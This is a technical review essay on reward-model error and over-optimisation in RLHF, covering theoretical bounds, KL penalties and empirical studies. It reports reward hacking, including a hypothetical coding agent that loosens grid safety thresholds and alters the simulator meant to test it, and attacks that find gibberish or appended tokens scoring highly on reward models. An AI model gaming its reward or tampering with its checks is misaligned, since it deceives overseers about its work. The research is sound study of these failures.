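### When is full optimisation catastrophic?

Optimising a wrong reward may cause only a nuisance, such as an overlong answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when it can lead to disaster. In the paper's model, a designer has a true reward r* between −1 and 1 for every outcome and gives an agent a learned reward r̂. The agent knows how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and follows the policy with the highest expected r̂.

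The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits r̂ carries about r*. If the designer conveys r* in a message of k bits, I(r*; r̂) can't exceed k.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without information about r* or the environment. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there. The second, V̄, is the best value an agent can achieve by fully optimising a reward that carries no such information. A superintelligent robot doing this might rearrange the whole world to suit an arbitrary objective. They have in mind cases where V̄ is near zero and V₀ is much higher. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline.

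Their first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that they are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about. To avoid catastrophe, the learned reward must then satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p)·KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The KL term treats the two values as yes-or-no probabilities, and it grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these probabilities. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to identify roughly 1/p safe ones.

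If V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the learned reward must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about r*. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so labels alone would require at least 4 billion comparisons. Pre-training text can supply more information about what people want, but a network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters holds at most 128 billion bits, so it couldn't be safe if p were below about one in 32 billion.

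Of these conditions, independence between outcomes is the most doubtful in practice, because it means that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. If the true reward were instead a linear function of 4,096 known features, 65,536 bits (16 per weight) would specify it to high precision for every possible response. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but rewards in different groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues call this an extreme case that probably never holds exactly. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, but nobody knows whether they have enough to make a safe reward feasible to learn.

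The bound is also weak for simple chatbots. If an outcome is the answer to a given prompt, the model can produce any answer at will, so p = 1 and the bound falls to 4 bits. The bound becomes demanding for agents that act over long periods in an uncertain world. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator meant to test its code.

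The theorem also assumes that the reward is fixed in advance and that the agent optimises it fully. Developers usually limit the optimisation, and they can correct a reward when they discover a failure. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually patch any one failure once they identify it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

Limited optimisation can do better than none. Their third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, gives the agent the objective

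λ·(expected r̂) − (KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a learned reward carrying no more than that and a level of pressure at which the agent's value exceeds V₀. The only substantive condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value.

The proof uses a learned reward that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. When λ is near zero, the true value changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between learned and true values across the starting policies. This covariance is positive for the reward in the proof, so a little optimisation pressure increases the true value.

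This is only an existence result, so it doesn't give a value for λ. It also doesn't apply to every existing reward model, because if the covariance is negative, even slight optimisation does harm. In the length example, a cap of 400 words gives the best possible policy, but a developer who knew to set the cap there would already know what the reward model is missing. A KL penalty limits optimisation without requiring that knowledge, though heavy-tailed errors in the reward can make it ineffective.

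### What a richer reward model costs

Improving the reward model can remove the limit error. In the length example, adding ℓ² as a second feature does this because the family then contains the true reward. With 10,000 comparisons, the search typically misses the best length by about 18 words, and expected regret falls from 9 to about 0.008.

But the extra feature increases estimation error. At 10,000 comparisons, it raises the standard error of the predicted reward gap between 400 and 1,000 words from 0.13 to 1.36. With only 100 comparisons, the search still has about a one-in-five chance of returning 1,000 words. Zhu and colleagues' bound grows with √(d/n), so a reward with ten times as many features needs ten times as many comparisons to keep the same guarantee. The extra feature also works only because the true reward is quadratic. If quality collapsed at 900 words, comparisons of responses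 up to 300 words couldn't reveal it.

Relaxing the Bradley–Terry assumption involves a similar trade-off. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) simulates an estimator that doesn't assume logistic noise in people's choices. When the noise wasn't logistic, this estimator had almost no bias, while maximum likelihood had a bias above 0.16 for one item's score. But maximum likelihood usually had the smaller bias when the noise was logistic.

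Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, allow some annotators to be more reliable than others by multiplying the reward gap by a factor that depends on the annotator's characteristics. The log-likelihood is then no longer jointly concave in the parameters, and their convergence proof assumes a starting point close to the true parameters. Part of the reliability factor must also be known beforehand, because otherwise reliability and reward can't be estimated separately.

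Giving a reward model richer inputs doesn't necessarily give it more information about what people want. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal states into the reward model and keep updating it during training. This raised win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%. But the updates use no new human labels. They treat the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest as preferred and rejected, so they can reinforce an existing bias.

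New kinds of data may help more. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference between the bars, and the response time 0.035 bits. Response times could therefore help distinguish a close call from a difference that annotators failed to notice, although judging angles is much simpler than judging answers.

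Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated bias. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% overall, but for sycophancy it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured sycophantic answers less often than people did and the new data widened that gap.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes.

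Ordinary tests can't rule out that a reward model would still be wrong with unlimited data. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can get identical results on a fixed set of test responses and still succeed with one reference policy, strengthen a different bias with another, and overcorrect with a third. This is true even if the testers know the true reward of every test response. The researchers recommend testing the optimised policy's responses, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

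## What breaks when the search is adversarial and the space is high-dimensional?

The worked bounds so far used a thousand policies or a single parameter, rewards with one or two features, and slopes of at most 1. A language model has billions of parameters, its reward model may have nearly as many, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever outputs score highest. Each difference makes a different assumption harder to satisfy, and some weaken the bounds much more than others.

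### The size of the class

The covering number of a policy class at radius ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain every policy in the class. Newey's proof only requires this number to be finite, but a bound for a finite sample requires its logarithm to be small compared with n.

In the one-parameter example, 500 grid points put every policy within 0.001 of one of them. With d parameters between 0 and 1, the same grid needs 500 values for each parameter, or 500^d points in all. The logarithm of 500^d is 6.2·d. Putting that into Hoeffding's inequality, again with 95% confidence, gives an error at the grid points of at most

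t = √((6.2·d + 3.7)/(2n)) ≈ 1.8·√(d/n).

With n = 10,000 ratings of each policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound grows like this:

| Parameters d | Logarithm of the number of grid points | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 62 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 6,215 | 0.56 |
| 4,096 | 25,455 | 1.13 |
| 161,000 | 1,000,000 | 7.1 |

Two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bounds in the last two rows are useless. A language model with 161,000 parameters would also be tiny. Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 1,240 ratings per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need about ten trillion ratings of every policy. A better proof could improve the constants, but probably not the √(d/n) rate. Kitagawa and Tetenov's lower bound for treatment rules has the same form, with the VC dimension in place of d.

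All of this is consistent with Newey's theorem, which keeps the parameter set fixed while n grows, so √(d/n) tends to zero. But if developers double the number of parameters whenever they double the data, √(d/n) stays constant. The theorem also allows infinitely many parameters, as long as the parameter set is compact. Compactness is a much stronger requirement in infinite dimensions, where a closed and bounded set may not be compact. For example, the points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on all lie √2 apart. A ball of radius 0.7 can hold only one of them, so no finite number of such balls can cover them all, as compactness requires.

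The number of weights can also overstate the size of the class being searched. Suppose a developer has finished tuning a model and now chooses only how often that model answers instead of π_ref. Both models have billions of weights, but the class of mixtures has one parameter, so the first row of the table applies. A covering number measures how many noticeably different policies a class contains, and nobody knows how many of those reinforcement learning can reach.

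### Too few comparisons per feature

The problem also arises in fitting the reward. Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward is logistic regression, and the classical theory keeps the number of features d fixed while n grows. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, analysed the case where d is a fixed fraction of n. Their features are independent and normally distributed, and the choices follow the logistic model exactly, so there is no limit error.

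Their main simulations used 4,000 observations and 800 features, or five observations per feature, which common rules of thumb treat as reasonably safe. The fitted weights centred on 1.499 times the true ones, so a reward gap that gives the better response a 73% chance of winning would look like an 82% chance. Fitted weights whose true value was zero had a standard deviation of 4.75, where the classical formula predicts 2.66. With ten observations per feature, the inflation factor was still 1.17. The inflation disappears only as d/n goes to zero.

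What would this cost a policy search? Sur and Candès don't ask, but their numbers give an answer. Suppose the search can pick a response with any feature vector up to some maximum length. The best choice points in the direction of the true weights, while the search picks the direction of the fitted ones. As a share of the best attainable reward, the search gets the cosine of the angle between them, which is

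α·γ / √(α²γ² + (d/n)·σ²).

Here α is the inflation factor, γ is the standard deviation of the true reward gap (√5 in their simulations), and σ is the spread of the fitted weights around α times the true ones. With five comparisons per feature, the cosine is 0.84, so regret is 16% of the best attainable reward, and the learned value of the chosen response is 2.1 times its true value. With ten comparisons per feature, regret is 7%. Collecting more data doesn't reduce either percentage if the number of features grows in proportion.

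The common factor of 1.5 does not affect an unpenalised search, because multiplying every score by 1.5 leaves their order unchanged. With a KL penalty, the factor has the same effect as dividing τ by 1.5, so the policy drifts further from π_ref than the developers intended. Sur and Candès describe a way to estimate the factor from the data and divide it out, but this does not remove the extra noise in the weights, which causes the regret.

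The assumption that fails is the bound on the Lipschitz constant Bₙ. For the log-likelihood, Bₙ was the average length of the feature differences, which is about √d if every feature has variance 1. This is bounded when d is fixed, but not when d grows with n.

With even fewer comparisons, no finite estimate exists. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) locates the threshold exactly for normally distributed features. If the choices are coin tosses unrelated to the features, a finite estimate almost certainly exists in large samples with more than two observations per feature, and almost certainly doesn't with fewer. When the features do predict the choices, the threshold is higher. The estimate fails to exist because of perfect separation, which means that some set of weights gets every recorded choice right. Doubling those weights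 makes every recorded choice more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of feature distributions and to other models of yes-or-no choices. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the correction for inflated weights doesn't help when there are too few observations for a finite estimate to exist.

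For a linear reward on 4,096 features, the threshold is 8,192 comparisons or somewhat more, so a million comparisons would be well above it. Developers who train the whole network have far more parameters than comparisons. These theorems don't cover networks, but the separation argument still applies. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up its last layer always raises the likelihood, so no finite weights maximise it. Developers get a finite reward model by stopping training early or penalising large weights, but which model they get depends on when they stop and how heavily they penalise.

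### Steep reward functions

So far the parameter has been a set of weights, but we can also treat the response as the parameter and the learned reward as a random function of it. If the reward model's error varies smoothly, accuracy on responses that annotators saw extends to similar ones they didn't see. Suppose the model is off by 0.1 at some response, and its error changes by at most S per unit of distance. At distance 0.5 from that response, the error is at most 0.1 + 0.5·S, which is 0.6 if S = 1 and about 250 if S = 500.

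An adversarial input is direct evidence of a large S. If two equally good responses lie 0.01 apart and their scores differ by 5, the error has a slope of at least 500 between them. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) states the converse for classifiers. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and its two highest outputs differ by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter the predicted class.

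Reward models do have such steep places, where a small edit changes the score a lot. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made edits that should not affect which of two answers is better, such as paraphrasing both or adding typos. In the mathematics part of their benchmark, the correct answers always used one format for the final result and the wrong answers another. Swapping the two formats cut ranking accuracy from above 95% to as low as 73%. They then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which amounts to penalising steepness. On the harder chat questions, the accuracy lost to edits fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy on the unedited questions also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%.

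Those edits were designed by hand, without a search. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to find meaningless strings that score well on the 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Random gibberish averaged −3.42, so the model scores typical nonsense correctly. The gibberish found by the search averaged +43.78, and all 800 samples scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A developer who tested the model on random strings would have wrongly concluded that gibberish could not get a high score.

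That looks more like the coverage problem than a failure of smoothness, since these strings are nowhere near a sensible answer and the comparisons did not constrain the reward there. But the reward did rise steeply in a second version of the attack, where the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about +7 on average and adding the last 256 raised the score above +30.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than just the final answer. They searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, it rose only from 0.287 to 0.352, and for a third model, also with 7 billion parameters,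 no attack raised the score. These figures are rough because each test used eight solutions, but the differences between models are large.

Tiwari and colleagues also mapped the scores around the tokens they found. On the small model, the high-scoring region was about twice as large as the one around random tokens. The peak is therefore broad, unlike the moving spike, which got thinner as n grew. Equicontinuity doesn't exclude broad peaks. A reward function can satisfy a Lipschitz condition with a modest constant and still be wrong throughout a gentle rise to a wide plateau of bad responses. A wide plateau is also easier for a search to find than a narrow spike.

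Worst-case slopes also exaggerate the danger in one respect. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the standard upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with its depth, but the slope near a particular input may be far smaller. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that the steepest local slope in an image network was about a thousand times the constant computed empirically, but only in a small neighbourhood. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that a perfectly robust classifier can have an arbitrarily large global constant, because robustness depends only on the slopes near actual inputs. This is less reassuring for a reward model under optimisation, because the search determines which inputs the model receives.

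### How much of a high score is luck?

Choosing the highest-scoring response favours large errors, even when the errors are independent. Suppose N responses are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The largest error is roughly σ·√(2·log N), which slightly overestimates the actual averages of about 2.5σ for N = 100 and 3.9σ for N = 10,000. The bound from Hoeffding's inequality also grows as √(log N) with the size of the class, so when errors are independent, that growth reflects errors that really occur.

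Score inflation in this example is 3.9σ, and regret is zero because all the responses are equally good. Now suppose the true rewards vary and are also normal, with the same variance as the errors and independent of them. On average, true reward then makes up half of any score, as with the noisy reward described earlier, because the true reward and the error have the same expected value given their sum. The following table gives all quantities in units of σ.

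| N | Learned reward of the winner | True reward of the winner | Highest true reward available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

Inflation, regret and true reward rise together. The table shows no over-optimisation by Aouad and colleagues' definition, and a developer who stopped at N = 100 out of caution would have given up nearly a point of true reward. The factor-two bound is very loose here. With 10,000 responses, the largest error in either direction is about 4, so the bound on regret is about 8, seven times the actual regret.

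Gao and colleagues show that when the true reward and the error have unequal variances, the real share of the score equals the true reward's fraction of the total variance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normal model to relate a reward model's accuracy to its regret. With equal variances, a reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it ranked 90% correctly, about 90% of its score gains would be real.

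These results depend on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues assume errors that are independent of the true rewards and either normal or bounded. Errors could instead be independent but heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are far more common than under a normal distribution. If true rewards are still normal, the response selected at very large N usually has an extreme error, whatever its quality. Its expected true reward first rises with N and then falls back towards the average of all responses. Selection can push it below that average only if the errors are related to the true rewards. In the gibberish experiment, the most overrated responses were also among the worst possible ones, so selecting for high error favoured bad responses.

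### A hostile search, and a class that grows

The factor-two bound also holds for adversarial searches if the class is fixed in advance, but an adversarial search changes how close to the bound we should expect to get.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared adversarial search with ordinary over-optimisation on three leading reward models. They trained one policy to find responses that the target model rates highly and a second reward model rates poorly. They trained another policy in the ordinary way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best results. A policy succeeded when the target model scored its response above an alternative that human judges thought better. The adversarial policies succeeded 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 18% to 24% for the over-optimised ones. Each figure is based on about 50 judgements. Many of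 the over-optimised responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

Let u again be the largest gap between learned and true value in the class. A covering argument gives an upper bound on u, and an attack gives a lower bound, because u is at least as large as the worst error found. In these experiments, ordinary training led to errors far smaller than the worst one, so a bound based on u would have greatly overestimated them.

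A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial responses to the training data as rejected answers, retrained the reward model, and attacked again. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and policies could train for two to three times as long before their quality dropped. That is a real improvement, but it concerns one method of attack. Tiwari and colleagues' third model shows how little such a result may guarantee. The token search had failed completely against it, but when they trained a policy on its scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model looks for the first wrong step, and this response had no steps, so the reward reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

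Training on the small model's scores failed in a different way. The reward rose above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, rephrasing the policy's solutions without changing their mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so that part of the gain came from style.

If the class grows during the search, whether the bound still holds depends on who decides how it grows. Suppose each policy appends a fixed string to its answers, and the search may use longer and longer strings from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With 10,000 human ratings per policy, the bound on the error is 0.028 for one-token strings, 0.24 for 100 tokens and 1.07 for 2,000. A developer can write down this sequence of classes beforehand and divide the 5% chance of failure among them, with half for the first class, a quarter for the second, and so on. This adds only 0.7 to the logarithm in the bound for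 each stage, and the bound then holds at whichever stage the search stops.

If the search can use the scores to construct new kinds of policy, no such list exists, and the bound fails as it did for the policy built around the sampled prompts. Retraining the reward model on responses the search has found also invalidates the original calculation, because the data then depend on the search.

### Useless bounds and working models

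A bound of 7 on a scale from 0 to 1 means only that this method of proof can't show that the error is small. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) proves that such a bound can be uninformative even when the error is close to zero.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input determine its label, and a very large number of others are pure noise. Gradient descent finds the right weights for the informative coordinates, but it also stores the noise from the m training inputs in the remaining weights. The stored noise is almost unrelated to the noise in a new input, so it has little effect and the classifier is nearly always right.

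Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input produces a dataset exactly as probable as the original. But the noise the classifier stored now counts against the correct label every time, so it gets every example wrong. Uniform convergence requires a small gap between sample error and true error for all classifiers on the same collection of datasets. A proof may exclude a few unlikely datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier fails on a different one.

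Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that if the true error is at most ε, the best possible uniform bound is still at least 1 − ε. This holds even when the class is reduced as far as possible, to only the classifiers that the algorithm actually produces, all of which are accurate.

They found the same pattern in trained networks. For networks that classify handwritten digits, test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by 70% and the bounds would rise more than sixfold. (With larger training batches the bounds behaved better.)

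Their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, and the bad datasets make a good classifier look terrible. For a search that maximises a sample average, underestimating a policy is harmless unless that policy is the best one, so the failure they exhibit is largely in the safe direction. A one-sided bound might avoid this failure, although they know of no simple way to make the existing tools one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that uniform convergence is still necessary if a method has to learn successfully on every distribution, but that it may be unable to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

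A bound can be too loose to be useful even when the prompt-sampling error is small, as Tiwari and colleagues' token attack illustrates. They chose 100 tokens using only eight flawed solutions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000^100 possible strings, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the prompt-sampling error at 8.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet when they added the same tokens to eight solutions from a later year's competition, the small model's average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924, nearly as high as on the solutions used in the search. The prompt-sampling error was therefore small, and the reward model was wrong by about as much on new problems as on old ones.

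## Does keeping the policy near its starting point restore a bound?

Keeping the policy near its starting point does restore a bound, but the size of the bound depends on how often the reference policy produces responses that the reward model scores very inaccurately. If a KL cap or penalty keeps the policy within K nats of π_ref, the learned value has to be accurate only for policies within that distance, and the bound no longer depends on the number of weights in the network.

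Here e(x, y) is again the reward error r̂ − r* minus its average under π_ref at each prompt. The error in π_ref's value is therefore zero, and we need to know how fast the error in a policy's value can grow as the policy moves away from π_ref.

Newey's proof covers the parameter set with many small neighbourhoods. A KL ball, meaning all policies within K nats of π_ref, is a single region and can be large. For example, a policy 8 nats from π_ref can always give a response that π_ref gives once in 3,000 tries. The distance measures also differ, because swapping two hidden units in π_ref's network changes its weights but leaves the KL divergence from π_ref at zero.

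### How much error fits within K nats

Suppose that e is σ-sub-Gaussian under π_ref, which means that for every number λ

E_ref[exp(λe)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

A normal error with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Bounded errors satisfy it as well, with σ at most half their range. For any policy π and any λ > 0, we can rewrite the average on the left as an average over π's responses and apply Jensen's inequality:

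log E_ref[exp(λe)] ≥ E_π[λe − log(π/π_ref)] = λ·E_π[e] − K.

Combining the two inequalities gives E_π[e] ≤ K/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice of λ is √(2K)/σ, which makes the two terms equal, and the result is

E_π[e] ≤ σ·√(2K).

The same steps with −e show that the learned reward can't understate a policy's true reward by more than this either. If σ = 0.5 and K = 8, then λ = 8, each term is 1, and the error is at most 2. By the factor-two bound, a search confined to the ball has regret of at most 4 relative to the best policy in the ball.

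In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) applies this inequality to the reward itself. If the true reward is σ-sub-Gaussian under π_ref, no algorithm can raise it by more than σ√(2K). For somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails, the bound has an additional term proportional to K.

The bound is nearly reached when errors are normally distributed. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 has K = 8.2, so the bound is 4.05σ, and the average largest error among 10,000 is about 3.9σ. Regret is usually much smaller than its bound. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal, both with σ = 0.5, the best policy within 8 nats would gain 2 points of true reward. A KL-penalised search on the learned reward gains 1.41, so its regret is 0.59, while the bound on regret is 4.

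This inequality has the form of Newey's Lipschitz-type condition at the single point π_ref, with σ as the constant and √(2K) as the function of distance. Unlike the classical theory, it covers limit error, because e is the whole difference between r̂ and r*. But collecting more comparisons reduces only the estimation part of σ, so the bound eventually stops shrinking if the limit reward is wrong.

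Even without limit error, σ can be much larger than the root-mean-square error ε that comparison data control. The earlier reward model, which is off by 1 on a response with probability 0.0001 and correct on everything else, has an ε of 0.01, but its smallest valid σ is 0.233. The bound for a policy that always gives that response (K = 9.2) is 1.0, which matches its actual error. If the response were a hundred times rarer, ε would fall tenfold to 0.001, while σ would only fall to 0.19.

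### The information a search uses

A related inequality bounds the prompt-sampling error. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) consider an analyst who looks at many estimates and reports one of them. If every estimate has σ-sub-Gaussian noise, the reported one overstates its true value on average by at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the estimates and the choice of which to report. If each estimate is an average over m prompts and σ instead describes the noise on a single prompt, the bound is σ√(2I/m).

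For a thousand policies, the information I is at most log 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so with 10,000 prompts and scores between 0 and 1, the expected overstatement is at most 0.019. If the search used only 1 nat of information about the noise, the limit would be 0.007, even with a million candidate policies. Randomising the choice reduces I, and Russo and Zou show that picking at random among the best m₀ of m noisy estimates lowers the limit from σ√(2 log m) to σ√(2 log(m/m₀)). These limits apply to the average overstatement over repeated samples, not to a single training run, and I is hard to measure for reinforcement learning.

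### What a KL penalty does to probabilities

A penalty also limits how much more often the policy can give any particular response. Recall that the best policy for a reward r with penalty weight τ is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/τ)/Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, both the exponential and its average Z lie between 1 and exp(R/τ). The ratio π/π_ref is therefore at most exp(R/τ), and so is the coverage coefficient C(π).

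With R = τ = 1, C(π) is at most 2.7. Reducing τ to 0.1 raises this limit to 22,026. For a reward model with ε = 0.01, these limits give a coverage bound √(C(π)·ε²) of 0.016 at τ = 1 and 1.48 at τ = 0.1, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The largest value C(π) can actually reach is about 1.3 at τ = 1 and 5,507 at τ = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues build *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* on this limit. "Greedy" here means fitting r̂ and using its KL-penalised optimum directly, without marking down uncertain responses. They measure regret on the penalised objective J(π) − τK(π), and for rewards between 0 and 1 they show that

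penalised regret ≤ (1/τ)·E_π′[(r̂ − r*)²],

where π′ is the penalised optimum for some weighted average of r̂ and r*. The error enters squared for the same reason as in the local regret bound. Since π′/π_ref is at most exp(1/τ), penalised regret is at most (1/τ)·exp(1/τ)·ε². For ε = 0.01, this is 0.00027 at τ = 1 and 22 at τ = 0.1.

The number of comparisons their theorem requires for a given penalised regret grows even faster, as (1/τ)·exp(2/τ). Suppose the true reward is one of 1,000 candidates, the comparisons cover π_ref's responses perfectly, and we want a penalised regret of 0.01 with 95% confidence. The theorem then requires about 120,000 comparisons at τ = 1 and 78 trillion at τ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. In their simulations, which used τ = 1, greedy sampling did almost as well as more elaborate methods.

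Plain maximisation fails at every sample size in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, which differs from the greedy theorem's setting partly in coverage. The theorem's requirement contains a factor that becomes infinite if the comparisons omit any response π_ref can give, and in that problem a₄ never appears in a comparison.

The other difference is what counts as regret. The penalised objective charges every policy for its distance from π_ref, including the best one, so a policy can have no penalised regret and still be far from the best in true value. Rearranging the definitions gives

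J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ penalised regret + τ·K(π*).

If the best policy always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 tries, K(π*) is 9.2. At τ = 1, the extra term is therefore 9.2, on a scale whose maximum is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.011, which makes exp(2/τ) about 10⁸⁰. A developer can in principle drive ordinary regret to zero by lowering τ slowly as n grows, but this bound would guarantee nothing useful at any realistic sample size.

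### Errors with heavy tails

The entropy bound assumes sub-Gaussian errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, no KL limit above zero limits the damage from over-optimisation. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every a > 0. If the learned reward has such a tail and a finite mean under π_ref, then for any M and any δ > 0, some policy within δ nats of π_ref has an expected learned reward above M.

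Their proof raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t. These scores average more than t, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The cost in KL is about

(c/t)·log(c/(t·P(score > t))),

which goes to zero as t grows, because under a heavy tail −log P(score > t) grows more slowly than t.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, and a policy raises this probability to 10/t. The last column gives the largest possible rise for a normal error with the same standard deviation (0.87) at the same distance.

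| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t under π_ref | Chance under the new policy | K | Rise in average error | Limit for a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.06 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.007 |

Kwa and colleagues show that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't move much when K is tiny. The policy in the last row therefore has about the same average true reward as π_ref, while its learned value is 15 points too high.

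Stochastic equicontinuity fails here in a way that resembles the moving spike. However small a KL ball we draw around π_ref, it contains a policy whose error is 15, so when we measure distance in nats, the error jumps at π_ref itself. (That reading isn't in the paper, but it follows directly from the theorem.)

Light tails remove this problem but don't guarantee a good outcome. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the true value of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as the penalty vanishes. This result depends mainly on independence. The weight exp(r̂/τ) splits into exp(r*/τ)·exp(e/τ), and because the error is independent of true reward, the policy favours high true reward exactly as it would without error. The argument requires the average of exp(r̂/τ) to be finite for every τ. An exponential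 tail doesn't meet this condition, although it counts as light under their definition.

An error can be light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, and still spoil the result. In their example, the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then almost always come from that middle range, so selecting ever higher scores never brings the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

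Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores on random strings had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the evidence in that case was ambiguous. Sampling can't reveal much about extreme tails, so they also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

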